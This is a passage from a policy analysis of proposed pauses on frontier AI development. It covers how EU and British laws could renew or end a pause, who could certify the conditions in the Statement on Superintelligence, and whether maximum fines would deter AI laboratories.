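A renewal vote deals with that problem, but EU legislators would have to start early. The Digital Omnibus took a little over eight months to go from proposal to law, so the Commission would have to propose an extension within about four months of the start of a 12-month pause, when it would have learned very little. The law could instead let the Commission extend the pause by delegated act, up to a maximum set by legislators, though a developer might argue that extending a ban is too important to delegate.

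Four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. They could therefore end the pause if it needed a vote to continue, or prolong it if it needed a vote to end.

The British draft gives a minister more freedom, because the Home Secretary can renew an emergency direction without a vote in Parliament. Suspension notices last for whatever period the minister specifies, with no maximum.

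A condition connects the pause to the problem it is meant to solve if someone can tell when companies have met that condition. Sanders and Casar tied their pause to a working regulator, which is easy to check but is little evidence of safety. OpenAI's proposal for common limits depends on reaching a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI, but a statute would have to define that milestone.

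### Who could certify the Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known condition comes from the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full wording. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement does not name anyone to decide when companies have met either condition.

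To judge whether scientific consensus exists, the EU could ask the Scientific Panel that advises the Commission on general-purpose models. The panel needs only a simple majority to issue an alert, but that would be too low for this purpose, because few people would call 31 votes to 29 a broad consensus. The law would need a higher threshold, perhaps 45 or 50 of the 60 experts. Whoever appointed the panel could also influence the result.

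The experts might disagree for a long time. Amodei believes companies can keep the risks of building AI very small if they make the right choices. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks it would probably also take an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Both men follow the evidence closely, so better information alone may not bring them to agree.

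The words "will be done" make certification even harder, because certifiers must also judge whether every company will use a method of control properly under commercial pressure. A panel of computer scientists can judge whether the method works in tests, but it has no special authority on management and enforcement.

Public support is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement's organisers found 64% agreement with it and 5% support for the status quo. That is good evidence of support for a ban, but a law would need to specify how much public support is required to lift the ban. Poll results might also differ if the question mentioned new medicines instead of extinction. The EU has no procedure for a binding EU-wide referendum, so a vote in the European Parliament would probably have to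 stand in for public consent.

These conditions would work better as advice to legislators than as an automatic trigger. The law could require the Scientific Panel to publish its vote, including dissents, before Parliament and the Council decided whether to renew a pause. Elected politicians would then be responsible for the decision, and a few holdouts on the panel could not prolong the pause forever. Supporters of the statement might reasonably object that this would let politicians resume development without any consensus.

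### What the fines would do

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, gives 7% of worldwide turnover as the maximum for breaking Article 5 and 3% for breaching the duties on general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, these percentages and the British draft's 10% produce very different fines:

| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models, 3% | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
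| EU Article 5, 7% | $3.5 billion | 26 days |
| British draft, 10% | $5 billion, plus about $6.8 million a day | 37 days, plus 5% of each further day's turnover |

A purely calculating company would discount these fines by its chance of being caught. If authorities caught half of all offenders, the expected cost of a $3.5 billion fine would be $1.75 billion, or about 13 days' turnover. A few months' lead with a better model could easily bring in more. The British daily fine adds little, because it would take two years to match the basic fine. Over a 29-day training run, it would come to about $200 million. Losing the model would hurt more, so the British draft's rule on destroying it may deter companies better than its fines.

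Both EU fines are based on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. A company whose turnover had just risen from $15 billion to $50 billion might face a maximum fine of about $1 billion for breaching Article 5. Before fining a provider for breaching the duties on general-purpose models, the Commission must also find that it acted intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

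A training ban would reveal a bigger gap in the fines, because a laboratory can train a model before it has sold anything. The EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a low turnover or a small balance sheet. An independent laboratory with 150 staff, no sales and billions of dollars from investors could therefore qualify. The maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company that breaches Article 5 is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, so for a laboratory with no turnover it would be zero. If legislators banned training, they should set a minimum fine based on the cost of the training run.
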